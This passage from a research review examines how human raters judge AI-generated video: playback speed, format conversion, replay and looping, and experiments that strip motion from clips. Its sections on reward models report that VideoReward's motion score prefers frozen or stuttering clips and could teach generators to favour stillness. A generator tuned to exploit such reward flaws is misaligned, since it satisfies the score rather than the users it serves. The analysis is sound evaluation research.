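Slow playback may also make clumsy movement look better. In *Is Beauty in the Eyes of the Beholder?*, non-experts rated Tai Chi performances at different speeds. Slowing the clips raised the ratings of middling performances, although the difference from normal speed was barely significant (p = 0.048). It did not affect the ratings of the best ones. If this applies to people in generated videos, raters may be more forgiving of stiff or awkward movement at half speed. Slow playback therefore seems better suited to checking clips for defects than to finding out which clip people prefer.

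### Clips that already run too slowly

Many generated clips look like slow motion at normal playback speed. Gao and colleagues trained a model to estimate, from the movement alone, the frame rate at which a clip would look like real time. Its average error was about 9% on camera footage with a known frame rate. They then applied it to clips that the 17 generators and variants produced from prompts that did not ask for slow or fast motion.

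On average, every generator's clips played too slowly. The gap was smallest for a small version of Wan 2.1, whose clips played at 24 frames per second but should have played at about 26. LTX-Video's clips also played at 24 frames per second but should have played at about 47, so they ran at roughly half speed.

Gao and colleagues also tested playback speed with more than 15 participants, who made 1,490 pairwise comparisons between versions of the same generated clip. One version was the original, one ran at a single corrected speed throughout, and one changed speed from segment to segment. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons gave the three versions preference shares of 19.0%, 44.2% and 36.9%, respectively. By that model, a rater would choose the single-speed version over the original about 70% of the time.

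Li, Gu and colleagues report that annotators prefer slow-motion clips without artefacts. This need not conflict with the result from Gao and colleagues, who played the same frames at different speeds, so the slow version had no fewer defects than the fast one. Raters may dislike slow motion in itself and still choose it when the faster clip is visibly broken.

Natural speed may not be the only reason for the preference. Playing the same frames faster also raises the frame rate, which people tend to like. Viewers tend to find real footage too slow, too. When Rossi and colleagues asked participants to adjust the speed of camera footage until it looked natural, the participants chose speeds that were 4% too fast for a walk down a street and 25% too fast for waves on a beach. A control with camera footage, sped up by the same amounts, would help separate these explanations.

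People are not very good at noticing when a video plays at the wrong speed. In *Low perceptual sensitivity to altered video speed in viewing a soccer match*, de'Sperati and Baud Bovy (2017) showed 100 students ten minutes of football played 4% or 12% too fast or too slow. None of them mentioned the speed when asked whether anything had seemed strange. The just noticeable difference was about 18% for these viewers and 9% in a second experiment where people knew they were judging speed.

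Errors can be larger when speeds vary more widely. In *Seeing Fast and Slow* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), people adjusted the speed of 111 videos, some of them in extreme slow motion, until the movement looked real. Their answers were typically off by a factor of about 1.6. Each video took around 40 seconds, which is far too long for a task in which raters compare thousands of clips.

Raters should therefore be more likely to notice that a clip is slow when it comes from LTX-Video than when it comes from Wan. The clip's subject also matters, because *Perceiving Natural Speed in Natural Movies* reports that a wide range of speeds looks natural in most scenes, but a narrower range does for moving people and falling objects. A man who walks too slowly will probably stand out more than a river that flows too slowly.

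Earlier clips can also affect how raters judge later ones. In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, people who had watched 30 seconds of slow motion thought clips of walking and running at normal speed looked too fast. Six slow five-second clips would give a rater the same exposure. The rater might then penalise a generator whose clips move at the correct speed, so it makes sense to mix generators within a session.

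### Native formats or one common format

A developer comparing different generators can show each clip at its native resolution and frame rate or convert all clips to one format. With native formats, votes may reflect sharpness and smoothness as much as the content of the videos. That is reasonable when the developer wants to know which generator people would rather use, because users also get the extra pixels and frames. But a reward model trained on these votes could learn to reward high resolution when the developer wanted it to penalise morphing.

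Converting clips to a common format removes that advantage but can alter their defects. *VideoScore* (2024), which collected human ratings to train an automatic judge, put all its generated clips at 8 frames per second by dropping frames from 24 fps clips and using software to create extra frames for 4 fps clips. It also cropped one generator's clips from 1,088 × 640 pixels to 768 × 480 to remove a watermark, which discarded 47% of the picture.

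Keeping one frame in three removes a single-frame flash two times out of three. If the flash survives, it stays on screen for 125 milliseconds instead of 42 and becomes easier to see. A patch that alternates between bright and dark every frame still alternates after the conversion, but at 4 cycles per second instead of 12. In the converted 4-frame clips, the interpolation software created about half of the frames, so a rater could blame the generator for a deformed hand that the software introduced.

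| Conversion | What it can hide | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping frames | Brief flashes and deformations | Jerky movement |
| Repeating frames | Little | Uneven movement |
| Blending neighbouring frames | Rapid flicker | Double images |
| Estimating movement to create frames | Jerky movement | Deformed objects |
| Shrinking | Fine flicker and small deformations | Loss of texture |
| Enlarging | Little | Softness |
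| Cropping | Defects near the edges | Missing parts of the subject |

Repeating or dropping whole frames avoids inventing new ones. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) uses this approach in an automatic benchmark that compares generated clips with simulated events. The software takes the nearest available frame for each moment and holds the last frame if a clip ends early. It does not stretch clips to equal length. These rules would be riskier with human raters. Converting 16 frames per second to 24 this way shows every second frame twice, which makes movement uneven, and raters could mistake a held last frame for suppressed motion.

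Differences in aspect ratio are harder to remove. *What Are You Doing?* (2025) notes that one of the generators it tested makes only portrait videos, and that comparing them with the original videos would be unfair. If an interface shows a 9:16 portrait clip and a 16:9 landscape clip at the same height, the portrait clip covers less than a third of the area of the landscape clip. Cropping the landscape clip to match could cut out the subject.

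The easiest solution is to compare generators that already share a format. In *From Scores to Samples* (2026), 42 people rated clips from two generators side by side. Every clip had 81 frames at 16 frames per second and a resolution of 832 × 480 pixels, so two fit on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen without shrinking. On a 60 Hz screen, both would play with the same slight unevenness, which would favor neither generator but could still distract raters from small faults.

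A generator usually keeps its resolution and frame rate after reward tuning, so developers who want to know whether the tuning helped can show the tuned and untuned clips without converting either. To avoid uneven playback, they also need a screen whose refresh rate is a multiple of the frame rate, such as 120 Hz for clips at 24 or 30 frames per second and 144 or 240 Hz for clips at 16.

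## Experiments on looping, replay and viewing time

A defect that lasts a tenth of a second takes up 2% of a five-second clip, and a rater looking elsewhere in the picture will probably miss it. A second viewing gives the rater another chance to see it. Researchers have shown people generated clips twice, looped them, or allowed unlimited replay. But none of the experiments described here compared one viewing with two on the same generated clips, so it is unclear how much a second viewing helps.

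### Watching a generated clip twice

In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 90 people in two experiments. In the first, 40 people each watched ten real clips and ten made by Google's Veo 3.1. Veo generated each of its clips from the first frame and a description of a real clip, so each scene had a real and a generated version, but no participant saw both. Every five-second clip played twice, with a three-second black screen in between. Participants then said whether the clip was real or AI-generated, and were right 78.4% of the time.

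The researchers compared each person's gaze with the predictions of a computer model that uses only the clip's appearance to predict where people will look. For generated clips, the correlation between gaze and prediction fell from 0.60 on the first viewing to 0.55 on the second. One clip showed juice pouring from a dispenser, but the liquid level wrongly stayed the same. People mostly watched the stream on the first viewing and paid more attention to the level on the second.

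Shi and colleagues suggest that viewers first follow the most eye-catching movement and then search for mistakes. However, the correlation also fell for real clips, from 0.59 to 0.53. Participants did not know which clips were real, so they may have searched those for mistakes too, or they may have looked elsewhere because they had already seen the main event. A group that watched everything twice without trying to spot fakes would help separate these explanations.

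Participants answered only after the second viewing, so the 78.4% does not show how much that viewing helped. The closest comparison is with an earlier experiment by the same team, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people saw each clip once. They were right 66.4% of the time overall, and 70.8% on scenes from the collection that the later experiment also used. The gap between 70.8% and 78.4% has a standard error of at least 4 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The two experiments also used different selections of clips, and the earlier participants had watched and described 20 other videos before looking for fakes.

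In the second experiment with double viewing, 50 people watched clips from five other generators and rated how realistic the generated ones looked. The researchers trained a program to predict, from eye movements alone, whether a clip's average rating was above the middle of the scale. The program was right for 62% of clips when it used how closely gaze on the first viewing matched the model's prediction, and for 67% when it used the same measure for the second viewing. Using both viewings and their similarity to each other raised this to 71%. Always guessing the more common answer would have scored 55%. Gaze on the second viewing may therefore be a better indicator of how people judged a clip, although the five-point difference is small compared with the variation between test runs.

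All the clips in the later experiments showed physical events, such as falling dominoes, and none showed people. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a second viewing helps people notice a face that slowly changes.

### How much a second viewing could add

Suppose two clips are identical except that one has a defect, and 30% of raters notice it in a single viewing. If those raters vote for the clean clip and the rest guess, the clean clip wins 30% + 35% = 65% of the votes. If a second viewing gives everyone who missed the defect another 30% chance, 51% notice it and the clean clip wins 75.5%. In general, if the detection rate for one viewing is d and the viewings are independent, the rate after k viewings is

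1 − (1 − d)^k

To show that two viewings work better than one, a researcher needs enough votes to distinguish 65% from 75.5%. For an 80% chance of finding a difference between two proportions p and q at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the number of independent votes needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

This gives about 300 votes with one viewing and another 300 with two. The table shows that each additional viewing helps less, which makes its benefit harder to measure.

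| Viewings | Raters who notice the defect | Votes for the clean clip | Votes needed per condition to detect the gain from the last viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 65% | – |
| 2 | 51% | 75.5% | 295 |
| 3 | 66% | 83% | 475 |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 735 |

More viewings can also widen the score gap that a reward model learns, which adding raters does not do. If everyone watches once, the clean clip wins about 65% of the votes whether there are 100 raters or 10,000, and a reward model fitted to those votes learns a gap of about 0.6. If everyone watches twice, the gap is about 1.1.

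### Why real viewings are not independent

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of noticing the defect. If instead half of the raters notice it 60% of the time and the other half never do, perhaps because their screens are too small, the detection rate for one viewing is still 30%. After two viewings, 84% of the first group have noticed it and nobody in the second has, so the overall rate is 42% and the clean clip wins 71% of the votes. Detecting this smaller gain takes about 950 votes in each condition.

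People may also look in the same places when they watch a clip a second time. Shi and colleagues found that gaze was more similar between the two viewings for AI-generated clips than for real ones. They suggest that generated clips give viewers less to come back to. Viewers may also have spotted something odd and returned to check it. Someone who watches a woman's face on both viewings can still miss a deformed hand at the edge of the picture.

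But a second viewing could also help more than the calculation predicts, because a rater who already knows what happens in the clip can look at the background. If 45% of the raters who missed the defect the first time notice it the second time, the overall detection rate is 61.5%, compared with 51% for independent viewings. The eye-tracking results provide some support for both possibilities, since gaze moved away from the obvious action on the second viewing but also returned to many of the same places.

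Repeated ratings by the same person are not independent either. In *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021), 20 people rated the same 110 four-second clips ten times, usually a couple of days apart. One person's ratings from a single round had a correlation of about 0.83 with the average first-round ratings of all 27 people who had started the experiment. Averaging a person's first four or five rounds raised the correlation to about 0.9, but further rounds did not improve it significantly.

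Adding people helped more. When each person rated the clips four times, the typical correlation was 0.92 for one person and 0.96 for four people. Averaging one person's ratings removes their random errors but not their lasting tendencies, and generous raters mostly stayed generous. People also became more critical over the ten rounds, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Pérez and colleagues could not explain this change.

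The same problem affects the number of votes an experiment needs, even when nobody rates the same clip twice. The first experiment with double viewing had 40 people making 20 judgments each, or 800 in total. If half of these people had watched each clip only once, there would have been 400 judgments per condition, which looks like more than enough to detect a gain of 10.5 percentage points. But some people are better at the task than others, so one person's answers tend to be correct or incorrect together. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between them is r, then n answers carry as much information as

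n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 400 judgments would be worth only about 138. It would be more efficient for each person to watch some clips once and others twice, because differences between people would then largely cancel out.

### Scores at half time and at the end

In *Perceptual Quality Assessment of Virtual Reality Videos in the Wild*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people to rate panoramic videos at two points during one viewing. The study used 502 videos, each about 15 seconds long, shown in a headset that let viewers look in any direction. After about seven seconds, a voice asked viewers to rate the quality so far from 1 to 5, and at the end they rated the whole experience. One group started facing a part of the scene chosen to give a poor first impression, often because it had visible distortions. The other group started at least 120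 degrees away, facing a better part.

| Starting view | Average score after 7 seconds | Average score after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.55 | 3.12 |
| Good | 3.06 | 2.56 |

Between half time and the end, scores rose by more than half a point in one group and fell by half a point in the other. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average over both groups, which went from 2.81 to 2.84, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.93). Averages could hide the effect of viewing time on ratings of generated video in the same way if longer viewing lowered the ratings of clips with hidden defects and raised those of clips whose appeal takes longer to notice.

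Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the recency effect, the tendency for the latest part of an experience to influence a judgment more. People who began with a poor view turned toward better ones, while those who began with a good view could come across distortions later. If recency also affects ratings of generated clips, a clip will lose more votes when a hand deforms near the end than when it deforms near the beginning and then recovers.

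The experiment is an imperfect guide to replay, because the second half of each video showed new events instead of repeating the first half. The same people also gave both scores, so the first may have influenced the second. Viewers of a flat clip also cannot turn away from a distorted part of the scene, although they can look elsewhere on the screen.

### Continuous looping and unlimited replay

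In *Understanding the Perceived Quality of Video Predictions* (2020), Somraj, Kashi and colleagues looped short clips until the rater was ready to answer. Most of the clips came from models that continue a video from its first few frames. These clips had four real frames followed by 16 predicted ones, and lasted five seconds at four frames per second. Their defects included blur, deformed objects and objects that vanished. Fifty people scored the clips from 0 to 100 while a real video of a similar kind played alongside as an example of a perfect score.

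Raters agreed closely: the average scores from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.94. But every clip looped, so the experiment does not show whether looping contributed to this agreement. High agreement also does not mean that raters noticed every defect, because two groups that both miss a defect will give similar scores.

Each session had 60 clips and lasted around half an hour. Raters therefore had about 30 seconds per clip, enough for nearly six loops if they spent no time entering a score. Even so, a clip in which a runner's shirt changed from white to black scored 55, above the average of 47 for predicted clips and well below the 77 for real ones. Raters may have missed the change, or noticed it but found it less annoying than the blur and melting shapes in other clips.

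People can misjudge clips even when they are able to replay them. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people whether 36 clips were real or AI-generated and let them replay each one as often as they liked. Participants were right 60% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time for clips generated from text alone. The researchers do not report how often people replayed the clips, and accuracy might have been even lower without replay.

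Replay also cannot reveal a difference that is too small to see. *Perceptual Quality Comparison Between Single-Layer and Scalable Videos* (Xue and Wang, 2012) compared two ways of compressing video at the same resolution, frame rate and compression setting. Viewers watched two eight-second versions in turn on a 4.1-inch screen and could replay the pair as often as they liked. Ten people who had to choose one version split their 540 votes 276 to 264. Six others, who were allowed to call a tie, did so 74% of the time. If a small screen hides the flicker in a generated clip, replaying the clip on that screen should not reveal it either.

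SAMVIQ, which lets viewers replay clips freely, needs fewer viewers than single-clip ratings but takes each of them longer. Recent papers disagree about how much it improves the results. *Video Quality Assessment for Resolution Cross-Over in Live Sports* (2025) describes single-clip ratings as quick and comparable in their results to SAMVIQ. *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites an experiment with three-dimensional graphics in virtual reality in which SAMVIQ was more accurate than single-clip ratings. The impairment scale, in which viewers rate a copy against its original, was the most accurate and fastest method in that experiment.

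None of these comparisons isolates the effect of replay. SAMVIQ viewers also have an original for reference, can compare versions with one another, and score on a finer scale. Since the impairment scale did even better in virtual reality, the original may matter more than free replay. If so, the same precision would be harder to reach with generated clips, which have no original.

An experiment cited in the same comparative study comes closer to testing repetition. It showed each panoramic video clip twice before asking for a rating, and compared the results with those from the impairment scale. Showing the clip twice gave slightly more precise averages and caused less motion sickness, and the scores from the two methods were highly correlated. But the impairment scale also shows each scene twice, once as the original and once as the copy, so the experiment did not compare either method with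 a single showing.

### What happens when a loop restarts

The jump from a looping clip's last frame to its first could make identity drift much easier to see. Suppose a woman stands still in a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, and her collar gradually becomes 12 pixels wider. The collar widens by only about a tenth of a pixel per frame, but it shrinks by 12 pixels at once when the clip restarts. This jump is visible because little else in the picture moves. The effect is like switching in place between an early and a late frame.

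If the woman walks across the picture instead, the restart moves her back to the other side. Her collar still changes by 12 pixels, but her whole body jumps by hundreds, and the background changes too if the camera has followed her. The restart is then more like a film cut, and viewers could easily miss the change in her collar. A pause or blank screen between loops could also hide it, even if she stands still, as blanks did in the change-blindness experiments.

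None of the experiments described here tested either effect. Somraj and colleagues' clips would have suited such a test. Each began with real frames and most got worse over time, so a restart usually replaced one of the most distorted frames with a real one. But the researchers do not discuss the restart, and the scores cannot show whether it helped anyone notice a defect.

The restart could also make clips with a lot of motion look worse than nearly still ones. A dog that runs 800 pixels across the screen jumps back 800 pixels every time the clip loops, while a dog that hardly moves returns to almost the same position, so the loop may look seamless. Raters who find the jump unpleasant, or blame the generator for it, will then favour clips with less motion. If the last frame and the first differ in brightness, the clip would also flash at every restart, which raters could mistake for flicker.

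A short grey screen between loops would show that the clip has ended and make the jump less abrupt, but it would probably also hide more of the drift. To measure this trade-off, an experimenter could add the same amount of drift to clips where the subject stays in place and clips where it moves. Some raters would see a direct restart and others a grey screen, with the same number of plays. A third group could see the same clips once, to separate the effect of the restart from the effect of rewatching.

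Looping has a clearer advantage for brief defects in the first second of a clip, which viewers may not recognise as faults the first time. By the second loop, raters know the scene and are better prepared to judge the opening.

### Free replay or a fixed number of viewings

Free replay lets raters spend more time on difficult comparisons. One viewing is enough if one clip shows a dog with five legs and the other is flawless, but a close decision may justify several. Raters can also watch again if they looked away or their browser stalled. These are good reasons to allow replay when the main goal is to find defects.

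The drawback is that some raters will replay more than others. In the earlier example with a 30% detection rate, suppose viewings are independent, half of the raters watch once and the other half watch four times. On average they watch 2.5 times, and 53% of them notice the defect. If half watched twice and half three times, the average would be the same but 58% would notice it. Each additional viewing adds less than the one before, so fewer raters notice the defect when the same total viewing time is divided unevenly.

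If paid raters earn a fixed amount per comparison, they also have a reason not to replay, because watching every pair twice lowers their hourly pay. Those who replay might then mostly be the most conscientious raters, whose votes could differ for other reasons. To measure the effect of replay, a developer would therefore have to assign the number of viewings at random, rather than compare the votes of raters who chose to replay with the votes of those who didn't.

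How often raters replay a clip could also depend on its content. They have more reason to rewatch a crowded street scene than a nearly still portrait. If they do, they will find more of the street scene's defects, which gives calmer clips an advantage. Fixing the number of viewings avoids this, although raters may still need more viewings to check a busy scene as well as a quiet one.

Fixed viewings are easier to report and repeat, and they let a researcher calculate a detection rate per viewing. But they don't guarantee attention. Neither does a minimum viewing time, such as the five seconds raters had to wait before answering in a trial with deliberately reduced motion, because someone can look at another browser window until the timer ends.

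The right number of viewings depends partly on the audience. People usually watch an advertisement or a scene in a film once, without searching for mistakes. In the earlier of the two eye-tracking studies, a generated clip showed a balloon bursting while one stick on a rotating device turned into two. People who only had to describe the video mostly watched the balloon, while those trying to spot AI-generated clips looked more at the stick. Replay gives raters who are searching for defects more chances to find ones that ordinary viewers would miss.

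Many social media apps loop short clips automatically, and a creator who plans to publish a clip will probably check it several times. Votes cast after one viewing would underestimate how much defects matter to these users.

A researcher could study the effects of one and two viewings in the same experiment by asking raters to vote after each. The change between votes would measure what the second viewing added. Some raters might stick to their first answer to appear consistent, so another group should vote only after the second viewing. If the two groups' votes match at that point, the earlier vote probably had little effect on the later one. Raters could then replay the pair freely and revise their vote, while the interface records how many times they watched.

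## Trials in which motion was deliberately removed

When experimenters add a defect to a clip, they know it is there, so a rater who votes for that clip either missed the defect or didn't mind it. Li, Gao and colleagues used this method to check whether reward models for video editing agree with people about damaged motion. Raters almost always chose the undamaged clip, but the damage also made the clips stutter, so the trial is better evidence about stutter than about suppressed motion.

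### How the researchers altered the clips

The clips came from video editors, generators that change an existing video according to a written instruction such as "make the jacket red". The researchers made several altered versions of each edited clip, all as long as the original. A hold-2 version keeps only every second frame and shows it twice, and a hold-4 version keeps only every fourth frame and shows it four times. A frozen version shows the first frame throughout. A version slowed fivefold moves smoothly through only the first fifth of the action.

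The table shows what a viewer sees in the first eight positions. A fractional number is a blend of two frames, so 1.2 is 80% frame 1 and 20% frame 2.

| Version | Frames of the original on screen | Who compared it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | – |
| Hold-2 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 | People and reward models |
| Hold-4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 | People and reward models |
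| Frozen | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Reward models only |
| Fivefold slowdown | 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2, 2.2, 2.4 | Reward models only |

People and reward models also judged a version in which the researchers warped the first frame of the edited clip to follow the movement in an unrelated video. For example, a woman's face might stretch along the path of someone else's arm. The movement is continuous but has nothing to do with what the picture shows.

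### What the raters saw

Li, Gao and colleagues recruited 25 people through the online research platform Prolific. They prepared 100 pairs of clips from 30 source videos. Thirty pairs compared an original with its hold-2 version, 30 with its hold-4 version and 30 with its borrowed-motion version. The other ten were control pairs of two unaltered clips. Five people judged each pair, for a total of 500 votes. Each rater also saw three practice pairs and two attention checks with obvious answers, such as an edited clip beside a black screen. Everyone passed the checks.

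The interface showed two clips side by side in random order, with the editing instruction above them. Both clips started automatically and looped, and raters had to view each for at least five seconds. Raters then answered "Which video better executes the instruction?" on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers merged the "clearly" and "somewhat" answers for each clip and dropped the "about the same" answers.

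Most of this setup helps raters notice the damage. The original and its hold-2 version are aligned, so a rater can compare a smooth movement with the same movement stuttering, and looping repeats the comparison. But the wording of the question may have had the opposite effect. If the instruction was to make a jacket red and the jacket is equally red in both clips, a rater could sensibly answer "about the same" even after seeing one of them stutter.

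### People and reward models disagree

The first row of the table gives the share of votes for the original clip. The other rows show how often each reward model gave its higher score to the clip that most raters chose. Random scores would match the majority's choice about half the time.

| | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Borrowed motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes for the original | 96% | 98% | 100% |
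| Composite score that includes frame similarity | 23% | 13% | 60% |
| VideoScore | 33% | 44% | 59% |
| VideoReward, overall score | 53% | 47% | 63% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality score | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| New motion-aware model | 90% | 93% | 77% |

In the control pairs, 62% of votes went to the clip the researchers had listed first, which is within the range expected by chance.

VideoReward, a reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on human votes, gives motion quality a separate score. Li, Gao and colleagues report that this score matched the human majority in 23% of the pairs with altered motion, although the three figures in their table average 20%. On 120 edited clips from a public benchmark, a hold-2, hold-4 or frozen version received the highest motion-quality score 98% of the time. The average score rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen clips.

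VideoReward's motion score rates a frozen clip above a moving one, even though it was learned from people's votes on motion. Those votes compared clips from different generators, and the calmer clips may have won because they had fewer visible faults. A model trained on such votes could learn to reward stillness itself. People who compare the same clip with and without its motion don't have that reason to choose the stiller one.

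Some models may also miss the damage because they examine only a sample of the frames. A model that takes frames 1, 5, 9 and so on would receive the same pictures from an original, its hold-2 version and its hold-4 version. When Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose AI model, scored another set of clips from 1 to 7, its averages were 5.29 for the originals, 5.38 for hold-2, 5.29 for hold-4 and 3.71 for frozen clips. Sparse sampling would produce this pattern, but it cannot fully explain VideoReward's motion-quality score, which was higher for the hold versions than for the originals.

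The motion-aware model avoids the problem by taking the differences between successive frames as an extra input. It was trained on hold and frozen clips, which partly explains its high agreement with people on the hold pairs. It did less well on borrowed motion, which was not in its training data.

### Less movement or a lower frame rate

Suppose a car moves 10 pixels per frame in a clip that runs at 24 frames per second. In the hold-2 version, the car alternates between standing still for one frame and jumping 20 pixels. It crosses the screen in the same time, so the hold-2 version has about as much movement as the original, but it shows 12 different pictures per second. The hold-4 version shows six, each for 167 milliseconds.

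When motion is suppressed, a dog that should be running stands still on the beach. In a hold-4 version, the dog still runs the whole length of the beach, but its movement is jerky.

The raters may therefore have been voting against stutter. Madhusudana and colleagues found that even the step from 24 to 30 frames per second improved ratings in almost every scene, and halving or quartering the frame rate is a much larger change. Raters who didn't care how far the dog ran would have voted much the same way. The screen's refresh rate is unlikely to explain the votes, because a 60 Hz screen would play a 24 fps original less evenly than its hold-2 version.

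Raters did not vote on any of the frozen clips, which have no stutter. They also did not see the clips slowed fivefold, which are closer to sluggish generated clips because they move continuously and cover less of the action. VideoReward's motion-quality score was higher for the original than for the slowed version in only 11% of cases, its overall score in 40%, and VideoScore's score in 74%. The motion-aware model picked the original in 95% of cases, although it had not trained on slowed clips, so it learned more than how to spot repeated frames.

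People rating the slowed clips could be reacting to the double images that blending creates rather than to the slower speed. A cleaner test would use camera footage shot at 120 frames per second, which can be shown at both speeds without repeating or blending frames. Keeping every fifth frame and playing the result at 24 frames per second gives normal speed, while playing every frame at 24 frames per second gives a fivefold slowdown.

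People seem to react less strongly to slowness alone than to stutter. Gao and colleagues' speed-corrected clips would beat the slow originals in only about 70% of choices, well short of 96%, although most of their clips needed a much smaller correction than fivefold.

### How dropping ties changes the result

Dropping "about the same" answers can make a weak result look strong. Suppose that of the 150 votes on hold-2 pairs, 48 had gone to the original, two to the altered version and 100 to "about the same". The original would still have won 96% of the remaining votes, even though two thirds of all votes were for "about the same".

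The published confidence interval, 92% to 98%, suggests that there were far fewer ties than this. The formula the researchers used gives an interval that narrow only if at least 133 of the 150 votes remained after ties were excluded. If 133 remained, 128 of them would have been for the original. That is 85% of all votes cast, which is lower than 96% but still a large majority.

This calculation assumes that the researchers excluded ties from the interval. The control pairs give some reason to doubt this, because their interval fits a full count of 50 votes. If ties were excluded, that would mean nobody answered "about the same" even when both clips were unaltered. Publishing the number of ties would resolve the question.

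### Damage that people miss beside a clean copy

Seeing an undamaged copy does not always make damage obvious. In *NRG-Twins*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people two copies of each real clip, one of which had a deformed region. Participants could say that the left clip, the right clip or both looked deformed, or that they couldn't tell. Each strength of deformation had six clips, giving 42 judgements per strength.

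The researchers measured the deformation as an angle seen from the camera. The table converts this to pixels for an example clip 848 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view.

| Largest shift, in degrees | Largest shift, in pixels | Correct answers out of 42 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 13 | 31% |
| 1.2 | 15 | 15 | 36% |
| 2.4 | 31 | 16 | 38% |

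Most raters missed even the strongest deformation. The defect resembles morphing, and the raters knew they were looking for it. This deformation affected a single region, whereas the repeated frames in the hold versions affect everything that moves. Increasing the shift from 15 to 31 pixels added only one correct answer, so the size of the shift may not have limited detection. However, the counts are imprecise because there were so few judgements.

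Most of the other answers were "can't tell", so this experiment also shows how much the treatment of ties matters. At 0.6 degrees, 13 of 42 answers (31%) were correct. If two people had chosen the wrong side and the rest had answered "can't tell", excluding the ties would have raised the reported accuracy to 13 of 15, or 87%.

For *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) altered real videos that lasted 19 minutes on average. In some, they replaced scenes containing movement with a still frame, and in others they moved five consecutive scenes to the wrong place. Online workers picked the intact video 95.9% of the time when the other had frozen scenes, and 86.6% of the time when the other had scenes out of order.

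The conditions made these defects easy to find. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, workers saw the two videos side by side, could jump to any point and replay it, and knew which quality they had to judge. For frozen motion, the instructions said that a video could be poor because it was too static. Workers could therefore look for a still scene, whereas in an ordinary comparison they would first have to realise that stillness was a fault.

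The researchers also kept only the pairs with clearly visible damage, because they wanted an easy test for automatic evaluators. They kept 333 of 444 pairs with frozen scenes and 285 of 444 pairs with scenes out of order. The workers who rated how visible the damage was had just chosen between the same two videos, so pairs in which people overlooked the defect were probably more likely to be dropped, which would raise the final accuracy.

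Accuracy for frozen scenes fell as the videos got longer (rank correlation −0.43). Accuracy for out-of-order scenes showed no such trend. A frozen scene is probably harder to find when more intact material surrounds it. People rating generated clips of a few seconds avoid this difficulty, but they rarely get a seek bar or a hint about what to look for.

GPT-5 did much worse than people, choosing the video with its movement intact only 35% of the time. Matsuda and colleagues gave it the centre frame of each scene and made the frozen scenes by repeating that frame, so the model must often have received the same picture from both versions. Frame sampling can hide a complete freeze as well as the milder hold versions.

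### Locating and grading defects in single clips

For *GeneVA*, raters looked for defects that the video generators themselves had produced. They had to watch each clip in full before they could move freely through it and stop on any frame. They drew boxes around defects, described them and sorted them into categories such as shape, motion and physics. The dataset covers 16,356 clips from three generators.

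Raters marked only about one defect per clip on average, so the limit of five probably mattered little. A bigger drawback is that the dataset does not include repeated annotations of the same clip, so there is no way to check whether an unmarked clip was clean or the rater missed a defect.

The raters also scored each clip's overall quality from 1 to 7. Clips with more of their area and duration inside boxes tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. A small deformity in a face may bother people more than a large one in the background. So even if raters can locate a defect, we can't infer much about how it will affect their votes.

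Boxes also suit some defects better than others. A rater can draw one around a melted hand, but it is less clear where to draw one when a dog should be running and isn't.

*MotionInsight* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had people grade motion instead of locating faults. Its 6,879 clips include real videos and videos from nine generators. For each clip, three trained annotators scored one named object, such as a volleyball, from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The table gives the annotators' agreement as Krippendorff's alpha. The last column gives the correlation, on a test set, between the annotators' average scores and those of one volunteer who had not taken part in the annotation or its training.

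| Quality | What annotators judged | Agreement | Volunteer's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object consistency | Whether the object keeps its identity, appearance and structure | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Physical plausibility | Whether its motion fits the forces acting on it | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Motion continuity | Whether it moves smoothly, without jumps or jitter | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Zhan and colleagues' annotators agreed least about continuity, which repeated frames damage, but Li, Gao and colleagues' raters were almost unanimous about repeated frames. The most likely reason is that the raters had a smooth copy of the same clip beside the stuttering one, whereas the annotators had to decide what counted as smooth. The clips with repeated frames may also have stuttered more than a typical generated clip.

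Agreement was much higher than the 0.34 that Zhang and colleagues found for motion quality in their evaluation of five generators. Naming an object and asking about one quality at a time probably helped, as did the choice of clips. The real videos averaged between 4.7 and 4.9 on a difficult part of the collection, while the clips from one generator averaged 1.3 for object consistency. Alpha tends to be higher when clips differ this widely, even if the annotators are no more careful.

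None of the three qualities covers whether there is enough movement. The dog standing on the beach keeps its shape, makes no sudden jumps and obeys the laws of physics, so it could score well on all three. Zhan and colleagues even tell automatic evaluators that a mostly static object is not necessarily poor if it suits the scene. The scores are therefore useful for studying identity drift, morphing and jitter, but not suppressed motion.

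### Noticing a loss of movement in ordinary comparisons

In an ordinary comparison, the rater does not see a version of the clip with its full movement. If a woman walks slowly across a room, the rater cannot tell from the video that the untuned generator would have made her walk faster.

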